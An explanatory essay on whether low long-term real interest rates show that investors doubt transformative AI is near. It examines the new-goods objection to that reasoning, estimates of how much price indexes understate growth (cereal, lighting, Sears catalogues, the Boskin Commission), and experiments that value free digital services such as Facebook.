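# New goods, hidden growth and what markets reveal about expectations of AI

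## What the argument claims and the economics behind it

The interest rate on a long-term government bond depends partly on how rich savers expect to be when the bond pays out. People who expect to be far richer later have little reason to save now, so they lend less and interest rates rise. Some economists have therefore used bond markets to find out what investors expect from artificial intelligence. In an online post of January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected AI to transform the economy within 30 to 50 years, long-term inflation-adjusted interest rates would be much higher than they were. Since rates were low, the three concluded that either such AI is further off than many people in the field believe or long-term bonds are badly mispriced.

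One of the main objections, the new-goods counter-argument, is that AI might create products people want to save for, such as medicines that add decades to life or forms of entertainment that nobody has yet imagined. Someone who expects such products may want to save for them, even while expecting to be rich. Saving would then stay plentiful, and interest rates could stay low just before a transformation. A new good here means a product that serves a purpose no earlier product served, or serves an existing purpose so differently that more of the old product is no substitute. A loaf of bread twice the usual size does not qualify, because two ordinary loaves do the same job.

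The dispute is about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on the economy rivals that of the industrial revolution. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), the academic paper that grew out of the post, defines it as AI that either raises the growth of world output above 30% a year or causes human extinction. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in a little over two and a half years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

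### Real output and the price of things that did not exist

Real GDP is an economy's output with price changes removed. If an economy makes only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $2 in one year and 110 loaves at $2.20 in the next, spending rises from $200 to $242, or 21%. But the price of a loaf has risen 10%, so the second year's output is worth $242 divided by 1.1, or $220, at the first year's prices. Real growth is 10%, the same as the growth in the number of loaves.

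With many goods there is no single price to divide by, so statisticians build a price index, a measure of how the cost of a set of goods changes. Real growth is then the average of the growth rates of all the goods, each weighted by its share of spending. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, the economist Philip Trammell (2026) gives the example of a good that takes 20% of spending. A 1% rise in its quantity adds 0.2% to the total. These weights matter for AI because a product can improve very quickly and still add little to the total if people spend little on it. If computing services take 5% of spending and grow by 40% in a year, while everything else grows by 1%, real GDP grows by just under 3%.

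Products also change from one year to the next. Suppose last year's phone cost $500 and this year's costs $600. If statisticians judge the new phone to be $150 better, the like-for-like price has fallen from $500 to $450, and the index should show a 10% drop even though the shop price rose 20%. This correction is called a quality adjustment. If statisticians undervalue the improvement, they will overstate inflation and understate growth.

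A wholly new product is harder to include in a price index because it has no earlier price. Economists' standard approach is to use the reservation price, the lowest price at which nobody would buy the good, as its price before it existed. Suppose three people would pay at most $50, $30 and $10 for a new device. Nobody would buy it above $50, so its reservation price is just over $50. If it goes on sale at $10, all three buy it and spend $30 in total, though they would have paid up to $90. The $60 difference is consumer surplus, the most that buyers would have paid minus what they did pay. An index that treats the device as though it had always cost $10 leaves out the fall from $50, and with it most of the benefit. Trammell notes that the problem is greatest when a product arrives free, as software often does. In the example, spending would then be zero and the surplus would be the full $90.

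### Why expected growth should raise interest rates

The interest-rate argument rests on the marginal utility of spending, the extra well-being that one more dollar brings, which falls as people get richer. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 podcast interview *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*, Halperin compared two people who each gain $900 a month. The money pays for basic necessities for someone living on $100 but changes very little for someone living on a million.

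Economists use a number called the curvature, θ, to describe how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises. If consumption doubles, marginal utility falls to half its previous level when θ is 1, and to a quarter when θ is 2. If θ were zero, marginal utility would not fall at all, and people would not care whether they consumed steadily or all at once. Time preference, ρ, is the rate at which people discount future well-being merely because it comes later.

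We can use these two numbers to calculate the return a saver will require. Suppose a household consumes 100 units of goods this year and expects to consume 130 next year, with θ equal to 1 and ρ equal to 1%. Because it will be richer next year, it values one more unit then at only 100/130, or about 77%, of one more unit now. Impatience lowers that value by roughly another 1%. To give up a unit today, the household therefore wants at least 1.30 × 1.01, or about 1.31 units, next year. It will lend at an interest rate of about 31% or more, and at lower rates it would rather borrow against its future income. But if every household is in the same position, they cannot all borrow, because there is nobody to lend. Their attempts to borrow push the interest rate up until the amount people want to borrow matches the amount others will lend, which in this example happens at about 31%.

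The 31% is a real interest rate, meaning the interest rate after subtracting expected inflation. (A bond that pays 5% when people expect prices to rise by 3% has a real rate of 2%.) Economists condense the reasoning into a formula, the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth rate of consumption. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and θ at 1 in their benchmark calculation. Per-person growth of 1% a year then implies a real rate of 2%, which is close to what rich countries have today. Growth of 30% implies a rate of 31%. The January 2023 post uses the same calculation with a slightly different starting point, growth of 2% and a rate of 3%.

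The predicted real interest rate depends heavily on θ. Chow and colleagues write the rule with the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which is one divided by θ, and report that economists usually set it between 0.2 and 2, which puts θ between 0.5 and 5. With growth at 30%, the implied real rate ranges from 16% to 151%. The size of the prediction is therefore very uncertain, but even 16% is several times any real rate in the historical data they assembled, where the rate never went above 5%.

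Comparing the prediction with the market requires a real interest rate that investors have agreed on. Most bonds pay a fixed number of dollars, so calculating a real rate from their yields requires an estimate of the inflation investors expect. Payments on an inflation-linked bond rise with a published price index, so its yield is already a market real interest rate. The US has issued these bonds, called Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), since 1997. TIPS yields are an imperfect measure because they include some compensation for risk and for the bonds being harder to sell, though Chow and colleagues think these distortions are modest.

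By this measure, rates have been far below 16%. The 30-year real rate in the United States averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a real rate of minus 2.4%. Rates have since risen. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded on March 31, Halperin put the American 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years. He thought central banks' fight against inflation was a more likely cause than expectations about AI, and he stood by the argument. He also said that growth of 5% a year would be astounding for a rich country but hard to detect in interest rates, which move by a few percentage points for many reasons. Low rates are evidence against a confident expectation of growth of around 30% a year.

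Every inference of this kind assumes that the people who trade bonds are reasonably well informed.

In this theory, growth affects the interest rate only by lowering the marginal utility of future spending, and an economy could grow quickly without that happening. One possible reason is uncertainty. Suppose a household that consumes 100 today has an even chance of consuming 200 or 50 in the future. On average it expects to be 25% richer. But with θ at 1, an extra unit would be worth half as much as today in the good case and twice as much in the bad one, for an average of 1.25. The household therefore values future money more than present money and will lend at a negative rate. Another possible reason is envy. If people cared only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's, growth that lifted everyone equally would not change the value of a dollar. Chow and colleagues discuss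 both cases and add new goods as a further exception. The risk of extinction would raise rates regardless of new goods, because people have less reason to save for a future they may not live to see.

### Where the new-goods objection came from

Economists had noticed long before the debate over AI that their models handle new products badly. In *New Goods, Old Theory, and the Welfare Costs of Trade Restrictions*, Paul Romer pointed out that the typical model implicitly assumes that the set of goods never changes. He showed that this assumption can lead economists to greatly underestimate the harm from tariffs. If the set of goods is fixed, the loss is on the order of the square of the tariff rate, so a 10% tariff costs about 1% of national income. If trade can bring in goods that are new to a country, the loss can reach twice the tariff rate, or 20% of national income.

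Trammell applies the same complaint to growth theory in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a recorded talk. He asks the audience to imagine that the Golden Horde, one of the successor states of Genghis Khan's empire, had only one consumption good, horses. A member of the Horde gets happier with more horses, but each one adds less than the last, and his well-being approaches a ceiling. Trammell's intuition is that a middle-class person in a rich country today is above that ceiling, so no number of horses could make a member of the Horde as well off. He sets aside the pleasure of owning more horses than one's neighbours by assuming that everyone's herd grows together.

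If that is right, growth in the quantity of old products steadily lowers the value of an extra dollar, but growth in the range of products does not. Someone in the Horde who came into extra wealth could buy another horse, while the same person with access to modern shops would find plenty of uses for it. In Trammell's model, growth of the product range offsets the effect of rising consumption on marginal utility. He defines this growth, written here as n, as the rate at which the number of goods that cannot replace one another increases. His 2023 paper on the subject, whose abstract appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods*, was mostly about other questions, including the long-standing puzzle of why people save so much when they seem so averse to risk. His explanation was that they expect a dollar to be more useful once new products are available.

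By November 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish had themselves cited Trammell's result in their academic paper and accepted that, if new goods keep marginal utility high, the prospect of beneficial transformative AI would leave real interest rates unaffected.

In January 2025 the economics writer Nicholas Decker argued in *Will transformative AI raise interest rates* that falling interest rates could signal the arrival of advanced AI. Growth, he wrote, consists partly of getting more units for the same resources and partly of becoming able to consume things that were out of reach before. Televisions, for example, have become both cheaper and much better. If goods kept their prices but improved greatly in quality, Decker argued, a dollar would bring more well-being in the future than it does now, so people would want to save more and interest rates could fall. This goes further than Trammell's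 point that low rates are consistent with great expectations, because it would reverse the original signal.

Halperin discussed the objection at length in the 2025 podcast interview and called it "one of the two or three best arguments" against his thesis, but he was not persuaded, for two reasons. He said that faster growth has historically gone with higher interest rates, even though new products were arriving throughout. He also said that people in an economy growing at 30% a year would be rich enough to afford life extension and other new goods without having saved for them. He allowed that AI might be unusually good at producing new kinds of goods rather than more of the existing ones. He did not know whether that could outweigh growth of 30%, and said that, as far as he knew, nobody had worked out how much of past growth came from each.

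Halperin's second reason narrows the disagreement to how people will spend their last dollar, which is what matters for the interest rate. A treatment that adds twenty years to life and costs a small part of a future salary would be wonderful, but it gives nobody a reason to save, because everyone will be able to buy it anyway. The objection stands if each further dollar after that still buys something precious, such as another month of health, because money then keeps its value, but it fails if the last dollar goes toward a slightly larger house.

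### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say growth figures will miss the benefits of AI may mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Claim A is that the statistics leave out gains that a better index would include. The agency may have misjudged the quality of phones, added a new device to the index too late, or omitted free software because nobody pays for it. Trammell calls these faults in execution "mere measurement issues", and in principle more data and better methods would fix them.

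Claim B is that even a perfect index can fail to track welfare. In his talk, Trammell argues that economists often mistake this failure for a measurement error. They see that measured consumption per person has grown by some multiple since the Renaissance, feel sure that modern life is better than that multiple of a Renaissance basket of goods, and conclude that statisticians must have overestimated inflation. William Nordhaus proposed correcting the index by using the income at which a person without a new product would be just as well off as with it. Trammell replies that in some cases no such income exists. If horses were the only thing on sale, no sum of money would make up for losing everything else in the modern economy. The problem then is the idea that consumption is a single quantity that can be compared across centuries, and measuring it better will not help. *When GDP Misleads*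 (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of the banker Nathan Rothschild, who had enormous wealth but died of an infection in 1836, when there were no antibiotics to buy.

Claim C is that an extra dollar may be worth as much to people in the future as it is now, even if they spend more, so low interest rates need not mean that investors expect little from AI. It is the only one of the three claims that answers Chow, Halperin and Mazlish directly. Suppose a household spends $100 on bread today. Later it has $200 and spends $100 on bread and $100 on concerts, which did not exist before and which it enjoys just as much, dollar for dollar. The last dollar it spends on bread brings as much enjoyment as before, and the last dollar it spends on concerts brings the same amount. The household's spending has doubled at steady prices without lowering its marginal utility, and this can be true even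 if official statistics record all of the growth.

Claim A, that the figures leave out the best of what AI will bring, does not imply claim C, that people will save for it. The future could be richer in good things than it looks without giving people a reason to save for them. For example, a free AI tutor might be worth thousands of dollars a year to a family and add nothing to GDP, as claim A describes, but the family would not need to save for it.

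Where the product costs money, the answer depends on θ. Suppose next year's loaf is twice as large as this year's at the same price, and the statisticians don't notice. Published growth is zero and true growth is 100%. A dollar next year buys twice as much bread, but the buyer is already eating twice as much, so each extra slice matters less. If θ is 1, a slice is worth half what it was, and the dollar keeps its value. If θ is 2, a slice is worth a quarter of what it was, so the dollar loses half its value and savers will want a higher interest rate before they lend. The dollar gains value only if θ is below 1, which is the case Decker needs. The Ramsey rule holds throughout if growth and interest are both measured in slices, but a bond linked to the faulty index pays in loaves. The statisticians' mistake is the same in every case, and correcting it would change the published growth rate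 but not what a dollar is worth to anyone.

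## What price studies show about new goods

Economists have spent decades estimating how much growth the statistics miss, and nearly all of this work concerns prices. Statisticians can measure total spending fairly well, but they find it much harder to tell how much of a rise in spending comes from higher prices and how much from more or better goods. If they overstate inflation by one percentage point, they understate real growth by about the same amount.

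### Where a new product drops out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which compiles the US Consumer Price Index (CPI), first surveys households to learn how they divide their spending among categories such as rent, food and clothing. It then chooses a sample of shops and particular items in each, such as one brand of coffee in one size of jar. Its staff record the price of the same jar every month. The bureau averages the price changes within each category, then combines the categories, weighting each by its share of household spending. Economists call this tracking of identical items the matched-model method. It controls for quality automatically, since each jar is as good as the identical jar a month earlier.

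The method does not work when an item disappears. *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues, 2017) reports that over 3% of the items in the CPI leave the market each month, a rate that would remove about 30% of the sample in a year. If a manufacturer has released a new version of its own product, the bureau can sometimes estimate the value of the changes. If the seller has dropped out, the bureau usually uses imputation, assuming that the missing item's quality-adjusted price moved in line with the prices of similar items still on sale. Between 1988 and 2004 it did this about 90% of the time when a producer stopped selling an item in the sample.

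Suppose a shop sells a lamp for $50 in March. In April a rival's lamp replaces it at the same price, but the new lamp is so much better that customers would have paid $75 for it in March. Adjusted for quality, the price has fallen by a third. But if the prices of other lamps have risen by 1%, the bureau imputes a 1% rise and then tracks the new lamp's price from $50. Products often disappear because better ones drive them out, a process economists call creative destruction, so price changes among surviving products are a poor guide to the quality-adjusted change when a product is replaced.

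Aghion and colleagues give an example of how this lowers measured growth. Suppose 80% of products stay the same and rise in price by 4%. Another 10% have been improved by the firms that already made them, and their quality-adjusted prices fall by 6%. The last 10% are better products from firms that have displaced a rival, and their quality-adjusted prices also fall by 6%. True inflation is 2%. The agency leaves out the last group and averages the rest, which gives 2.9%. If total spending grew by 4%, real growth was 2%, but the published figure is 1.1%.

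When a new product doesn't replace an existing one, the agency can track its price only from the month it joins the basket, so the index never includes the benefit of its arrival. If the agency adds the product late, the index also leaves out the early price cuts, which are often the steepest. The CPI did not include mobile phones until 1998, about 15 years after they went on sale in the United States.

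### Pricing something nobody could buy

John Hicks proposed the usual remedy, the reservation price, in 1940, as Diewert and Feenstra recount in *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2022).

Suppose a town spends $100,000 a year, and a new kitchen gadget goes on sale for $20. At a price of p dollars, the town buys 120 − 2p gadgets, so it buys 80 at $20 and none at $60, the reservation price. The buyers' surplus is the area of the triangle between the demand curve and the price they pay, which is half of 80 × $40, or $1,600. Without the gadget, the town would need roughly $101,600 to be as well off as it is with $100,000, so the gadget has cut the cost of living by about 1.6%, but a price index that first records the gadget at $20 shows no change.

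The result depends heavily on the slope of the demand curve. If a similar gadget were already on sale, buyers might stop buying the new one at $25. With the same 80 sales at $20, the surplus would be half of 80 times $5, or $200, and the cost of living would fall by only 0.2%.

Statisticians rarely see anyone pay a price close to the reservation price, so they infer the upper part of the demand curve from sales at ordinary prices. A cautious method extends the curve in a straight line from the current price. On most real curves, buyers drop out more slowly as the price rises, so the straight line gives a lower bound on the surplus.

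In 1994 Robert Feenstra published a formula that avoids estimating the reservation price:

change in the cost of living = P × (λₜ / λₜ₋₁)^(1/(σ − 1))

P is an ordinary price index for the goods on sale in both periods. λₜ is those goods' share of this period's spending, and λₜ₋₁ is their share of last period's. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily buyers switch between goods when relative prices change, and it must be greater than 1. Suppose the prices of existing goods stay the same, no goods disappear, and a new good takes 10% of spending. Then P is 1, λₜ is 0.9 and λₜ₋₁ is 1. If σ is 2, the cost of living falls to 90% of its previous level. If σ is 4, it falls only to about 96.5%.

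When σ is high, the new good closely resembles the old ones, and buyers may have moved to it for a slight advantage. When σ is low, the same 10% of spending means that people have found something they could not get before. Diewert and Feenstra calculated what such a good is worth to buyers, as a percentage of their total spending:

| σ | Gain by Feenstra's formula | Straight-line lower bound |
|---|---|---|
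| 2 | 11.1% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| 6 | 2.1% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The formula probably exaggerates the value of new goods, because it assumes that a product would still have some buyers at any price. Diewert and Feenstra tested it on three years of sales of 19 varieties of frozen orange juice at a supermarket near Chicago, two of which arrived in the ninth month. Their arrival was worth 0.83% of spending on frozen juice according to Feenstra's formula, with σ estimated at 6.62. It was worth 0.13%, about a sixth as much, according to a more flexible model that allowed some juices to be closer substitutes than others.

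### Light, cereal and mail-order catalogues

William Nordhaus avoided demand curves by studying a good whose benefit he could measure directly. People buy candles, lamp oil and bulbs for light, which is measured in lumens. According to Human Progress, a website that collects data on living standards, Nordhaus's figures put a whale-oil candle at about 0.1 lumens per watt, an electric bulb of 1883 at 2.6, and a compact fluorescent bulb of 1992 at 68. He estimated that 1,000 lumen-hours, a little more than an old 60-watt bulb gives in an hour, took Paleolithic people 58 hours of work, mostly gathering wood. The same light required about five hours of work by 1800 and less than a second by 1992.

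A conventional index tracks the price of candles, then lamps, then bulbs, and misses most of the fall in the price of light when buyers switch from one to the next. The economist Paul Ormerod reports that, by Nordhaus's estimate, the conventional price of light rose 900 to 1,600 times more than the true price over two centuries, a bias of about 3.5% a year. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate history of lighting in the United Kingdom, found that light cost less than a three-thousandth as much in 2000 as in 1800. But households spend little on light. If light takes up 1% of their budgets, a 3.5% annual error in its price changes measured growth by less than 0.04 percentage points.

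*Valuation of New Goods under Perfect and Imperfect Competition* (Hausman, 1996) applied the reservation-price method to Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a product that seems barely new. General Mills launched the cereal in 1989, when it already sold plain and honey-nut Cheerios. Using supermarket data from several cities, Hausman modelled how much shoppers spent on cereal, how they divided that spending among types such as children's and family cereals, and which brand they chose. He estimated that demand for the new cereal would have fallen to zero at $7.14, about twice its average price of $3.48. He put buyers' surplus at $78.1 million a year, or about 31 cents for each American. Even with the straight-line method, the reservation price was about 65% above the actual price.

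Brands introduced in the previous ten years made up about a quarter of cereal consumption. Hausman calculated that if shoppers valued them all as they valued Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, a price index that ignored their arrival would be about 25% too high, a bias of more than 2% a year over the decade. He lowered the estimate to 20% because a new brand can help its maker raise prices on its older ones. When the price of Honey-Nut Cheerios rises, some shoppers who abandon it will now buy Apple-Cinnamon Cheerios, so General Mills loses fewer customers.

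In a comment printed with the paper, the economist Timothy Bresnahan was not convinced by Hausman's method of estimating demand. To estimate a demand curve, an economist needs price changes that were not caused by changes in demand, and Hausman used prices in other cities to find them. If the price of Cheerios rises in both Boston and Chicago, the likely cause is a rise in the cost of making them. But a national advertising campaign could also raise both prices and sales in every city. An economist who overlooked the campaign would see people buying at least as much as before at a higher price and conclude that they cared little about the price. The estimated demand curve would then be too steep, which would make the estimated surplus too large.

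Bresnahan also objected to the reduction from 25% to 20%. Hausman had assumed that rivals such as Kellogg would keep their prices fixed, but a new competitor usually pushes prices down. Correcting this would tend to increase the estimated benefit to shoppers, while correcting for advertising would reduce it. Bresnahan concluded that the value of the new cereal was still unknown.

A 2026 study by Verónica Bäcker-Peral and Benjamin Wittenbrink of MIT covers far more products. They built a price index from 5.1 million product listings in Sears catalogues published between 1900 and 1990, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Cataloging Growth* (2026). They used language models to extract each product's details and then estimated how prices varied with those details, a technique called hedonic adjustment. City Journal's *Yes, GDP Is Flawed, but in Which Direction?* (2026) explains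 it with vacuum cleaners. If 10% more suction normally adds $10 to the price, a $10 rise that comes with 10% more suction is not inflation. The catalogues contain many such improvements. For example, $5.98 bought a plaid gingham dress in 1922, a silk and wool dress with embroidered sleeves in 1925, and a more ornate all-silk dress in 1928.

American consumption of goods grew 10.3-fold between 1900 and 1990 when measured with standard price indexes, and 39-fold with the new index. The new index raises estimated annual growth from about 2.6% to 4.2%, a difference of roughly 1.5 percentage points. The gap was largest before the Second World War, which reverses the usual view that consumption of goods grew more slowly before 1945 than after.

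The 39-fold figure covers only goods, not services such as medical care and education. It also mostly reflects improvements to existing products. Hedonic adjustment can value a stronger vacuum cleaner because weaker ones have prices, but the first vacuum cleaner had no earlier model to compare it with. The surplus from wholly new products would add to this figure.

Robert Gordon had already used the Sears catalogues to study clothing and found an error in the opposite direction. In *Apparel Prices 1914-1993 and the Hulten/Bruegel Paradox*, he compared a hedonic index of women's dresses with a matched-model index, which missed a significant part of the price increases that came with style changes. If a shop raises prices only when it brings in a new range, an index that compares unchanged dresses will record almost no inflation.

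The paradox in Gordon's title, named after the economist Charles Hulten and the painter Pieter Bruegel, gives reason to doubt that statistics have greatly understated growth for centuries. British GDP per person rose about 15-fold between 1800 and 2000. If true growth was one percentage point a year faster, the rise was about 110-fold. Assuming an average income of $30,000 a year in 2000, the average person in 1800 would then have lived on the equivalent of about 75 cents a day. Carrying the same bias back to the 1560s, when Bruegel painted peasants eating and drinking at a wedding, reduces this to about seven cents, too little to survive on. The bias must therefore have been smaller in some periods than in others. This fits what Nordhaus said in an NPR report, that lighting improved very little for thousands of years and then enormously from about 1800.

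### Estimates for the whole economy

The best-known official estimate came from the Boskin Commission, a group of economists who reported to the US Senate in 1996. They concluded that the CPI overstated the annual rise in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points, of which about 0.6 came from new products and better quality. Much of the rest arose because households switch to goods that have become relatively cheaper, while the index is still based on the old basket. Hausman (2002), in *Sources of Bias and Solutions to Bias in the CPI*, pointed out that this switching gets the most attention but has only a second-order effect, which is negligible when price changes are small, while new goods and quality improvements have first-order effects.

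Mark Bils and Peter Klenow looked for quality improvements that the bureau had recorded as inflation. They studied 66 durable goods, about 12% of consumer spending, and measured how much more rich households paid for each than poor households did. If the rich buy much more expensive sofas but only slightly more expensive irons, sofas should improve faster than irons as the country gets richer. Between 1980 and 1996, the goods expected to improve faster also had higher recorded inflation. Bils and Klenow estimated that quality rose by about 3.7% a year and that the bureau had recorded 2.2 points of this as higher prices. Because these goods made up only 12% of spending, this would have overstated overall inflation by about a quarter of a point a year. In a companion paper, they argued that the variety of goods had been growing faster than before.

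Christian Broda and David Weinstein used barcodes in household shopping records to track which products appeared and disappeared, mainly food and other everyday goods. With Feenstra's approach, they put the bias at about 0.8 percentage points a year. The bureau makes large adjustments for quality, which by one calculation took 1.8 percentage points off CPI inflation in 1995, but Aghion and colleagues note that Broda and Weinstein assumed it made none. In *Using Machine Learning to Construct Hedonic Price Indices*, Cafarella, Ehrlich and colleagues (2023) valued the features of supermarket food directly. Their adjustment reduced cumulative food inflation between 2007 and 2015 from 5.9% to 2.8%, or by about 0.4 points a year.

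Aghion and colleagues set out to measure the error from imputation across the whole private economy outside farming. They reasoned that surviving products should keep the same share of sales if they are as good value as everything else, so if new products steadily take sales from them, the new products must be better value. Because nobody has sales records for every product in the country, they used employment at individual workplaces instead. They counted a new workplace only once it was five years old, to give it time to find customers.

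With σ set at 4, an earlier version of *Missing Growth from Creative Destruction* (2019) estimated that official figures missed 0.64 percentage points of productivity growth a year between 1983 and 2013, about a quarter of the true total of 2.51%. The estimate rises to 0.96 if σ is 3, and it falls to 0.20 if new workplaces count as soon as they open. Almost none of the missing growth was in manufacturing. Restaurants and hotels had the most, at 1.64 points a year, followed by retail and health care. Part of the retail figure may come from large chains opening in more places, which is convenient for shoppers but has little to do with invention. The overall estimate in the published version was about half a percentage point.

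The same economists used a second method, which gives some idea of how much growth came from new products. They modelled an economy in which firms improve their own products, take over rivals' products with better versions or invent additional ones, and adjusted the rates of each until the model matched American data on how firms grow, hire and close. By this method, official figures understated growth by 0.60 to 1.25 percentage points a year, depending on the decade. About 80% of the missing growth came from firms displacing rivals. The rest came from additional products and amounted to 0.1 to 0.3 points a year, or 6% to 9% of all growth. Basil Halperin said in his 2025 podcast interview that he knew of no attempt to divide past growth between new kinds of goods and more of the old ones, but this estimate comes close to doing so.

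However, the model's new varieties are not quite new goods in Trammell's sense, because it gives every pair of products the same σ of 4. The first antibiotic therefore counts as no more distinctive than another brand of soap. In *New Goods and the Transition to a New Economy*, Greenwood and Uysal (2004) used a model of the spread of new goods to explain why food fell from 44% of the American household budget around 1900 to 15% a century later. They estimated that economic welfare in the United States grew by at least 1.5% a year between 1800 and 2000, and perhaps as much as 10%, depending on the measure. Over 200 years, the lower rate gives about a 20-fold increase and the higher rate a nearly 200-million-fold increase. Price data cannot settle how much new goods have contributed if economists do not agree on what they are measuring.

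### Could the bias hide a transformation?

Growth of 3% and growth of 30% are 27 percentage points apart. The main estimates of bias are far smaller:

| Study | Coverage | Bias, percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Cafarella and colleagues | US food, 2007–2015 | about 0.4 |
| Aghion and colleagues, market shares | US private economy outside farming, 1983–2013 | 0.64 |
| Broda and Weinstein | US household shopping, mainly food and everyday goods | 0.8 |
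| Boskin Commission | US consumer prices | 1.1 |
| Aghion and colleagues, model of firms | US private economy outside farming, 1983–2013 | 0.60–1.25 |
| Bäcker-Peral and Wittenbrink | US consumer goods, 1900–1990 | about 1.5 |
| Hausman | US breakfast cereal | about 2 |
| Nordhaus | Light, about 1800–1992 | about 3.5 |

The figures overlap, so adding them would count some errors twice. The bias may also not be a fixed number of percentage points, because faster innovation would probably give statisticians more to miss. But even if they missed the same proportion of growth as in the past, official figures would still show a transformation. If they missed a quarter, true growth of 30% would appear as 22.5%. If they missed 43%, the highest proportion Aghion and colleagues found with either method, it would appear as about 17%. They would have to miss nine-tenths of true growth for the official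 figure to be 3%.

Economists have already debated whether official statistics missed a technological boom. US output per hour grew by about 2.8% a year from 1995 to 2004 but only 1.3% a year over the following decade, while smartphones and social media were spreading. Some suspected that growth had continued unrecorded. Because a constant bias would have lowered measured growth equally in both periods, the statistics would have to have understated annual growth by about 1.5 percentage points more after 2004 than before to explain the slowdown.

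Two studies from 2016, by Chad Syverson and by David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf, concluded that mismeasurement of information technology could not explain the productivity slowdown, because the sector is too small a part of the economy. Syverson estimated that the slowdown had reduced annual US output by about $2.7 trillion, far more than any estimate he found of the unrecorded benefits of the internet. He also found that productivity had not slowed more in countries that produced or used more information technology. Byrne and his co-authors found that statisticians had also underestimated improvements in computers before 2004, when more of the hardware was made in America, so correcting the figures made the slowdown slightly larger.

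These results did not rule out a growing error elsewhere in the economy, but Aghion and colleagues found little sign of one. Between 1996–2005 and 2006–2013, official productivity growth fell by 1.70 percentage points. They estimated with their market-share method that missing growth rose by only 0.19 points, enough to explain about a ninth of the slowdown. In their model of firms, missing growth fell from 1.13 points to 0.60 over roughly the same period, which would make the true slowdown worse than the official one. Neither method captures much of the value of free online services, which economists have tried to measure with surveys.

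Some attempts to correct the statistics may overshoot. Argente, Hsieh and Lee (2026), in *Inferring Prices from Quantities*, argue that a price index has two opposing errors. It misses some improvements in quality and variety, but it also gives products the wrong weights when economists misclassify new varieties. For example, if a soup gets a new label and barcode, an economist may mistake it for a new product and credit shoppers with a gain they never had. The usual corrections can therefore make an index less accurate, as Chicago Booth's *Is Inflation Being Understated?* explains. In the other direction, Redding and Weinstein (2019), in *Measuring Aggregate Price Indexes with Taste Shocks*, showed that a common index overstates inflation when tastes change, because it gives too little weight to products that have become both more popular and, in effect, cheaper.

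The bias may not stay small. The Sears study suggests that it was much larger before the Second World War than after it, and AI could bring another period of large errors. The estimates of σ also come largely from products such as juice, which have close substitutes. As σ approaches 1, the gain in Feenstra's formula grows without limit. At a σ of 1.1, a new good that took 10% of spending would be worth nearly twice the buyers' entire budget. A treatment that halted ageing might be that valuable, but we can't estimate its value from supermarket records. Statisticians' tools are improving, however. *Quality Adjustment at Scale* (Ehrlich, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2025) showed that agencies could use machine learning and shops' sales records to adjust for quality across very large numbers of products.

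A single treatment of this kind would cause an enormous error only once, when it arrived. For true growth to stay at 30% a year while published growth was 3%, AI would have to keep producing improvements that statisticians missed. If AI products took 20% of spending, their true output would have to grow about 135 percentage points a year faster than the statistics recorded. The corresponding gap for light was about 3.5 percentage points a year.

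## What people say they would accept to give up digital products and AI

Price studies begin with sales, so they cannot value a product that people use for free. A free product adds nothing to GDP however many people use it, and it can even reduce measured output. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2023), in *GDP-B*, give the example of a household that buys a $200 camera and a $300 phone one year, and only a $300 phone with a built-in camera the next. The household can still take photographs, but its recorded spending on devices has fallen from $500 to $300. Unless statisticians adjust the phone's price for the new camera, they will record a fall in output.

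Advertising pays for some free services, but the amount advertisers spend is a poor measure of what those services are worth to users. Advertisers pay for the number of people who see an advertisement, whether or not those people enjoy the accompanying video. The cost of advertising enters GDP only indirectly, through the prices of the advertised products. Some economists have therefore tried to value free products by offering people money to stop using them.

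### Paying people to leave Facebook

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, recruited representative samples of American Facebook users in the summers of 2016 and 2017. They asked each person one question, which was whether they would rather keep Facebook or give it up for a month in return for a sum that varied between $1 and $1,000. They told participants that they would carry out the choices of one in every 200 people, and would pay those who had chosen the money after checking that they had stayed off Facebook. This gave people a reason to answer honestly, because someone willing to leave for $40 would lose out by refusing $50.

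A person's willingness to accept is the smallest sum they would take to give something up. For a free product, all of it is consumer surplus. In this kind of experiment, researchers offer people set sums to give up a product, so nobody has to name a price. If 70% of people offered $10 keep Facebook, but only 40% of those offered $80 do, the researchers can plot these shares against the offers to draw a demand curve. The median value is the offer that half of users would refuse.

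The median user wanted $48.49 to leave Facebook for a month in 2016 and $37.76 in 2017. The margins of error overlap, so the value may not have fallen. People who spent more time on Facebook or had more friends there wanted more money. People who also used Instagram or YouTube wanted less, as we would expect if those services partly substitute for Facebook.

The same researchers ran a smaller experiment with students in a European laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook, €59 for digital maps and nothing for Twitter. In interviews afterwards, students said they used WhatsApp to organise their lives with family, friends and classmates. A student who leaves alone loses contact with everyone who stays. If the whole class left together, they could move to another app and lose much less, so adding up the students' individual answers would overstate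 what WhatsApp is worth to them as a group.

Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers valued whole categories of products by putting cheaper, hypothetical questions to American internet users, and collected about 65,000 answers. They asked people to imagine losing every search engine, or every email service, for a year. The median values in 2017 were $17,530 for search engines, $8,414 for email, $3,648 for maps, $1,173 for video and $322 for social media. Adding online shopping, music and messaging brings the total for all eight categories to about $32,000, more than half of American GDP per person that year. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *The value of Facebook and other digital services* (2018), found the figure for search engines hard to believe and said he valued digital maps at close to zero because he did not know how to use them.

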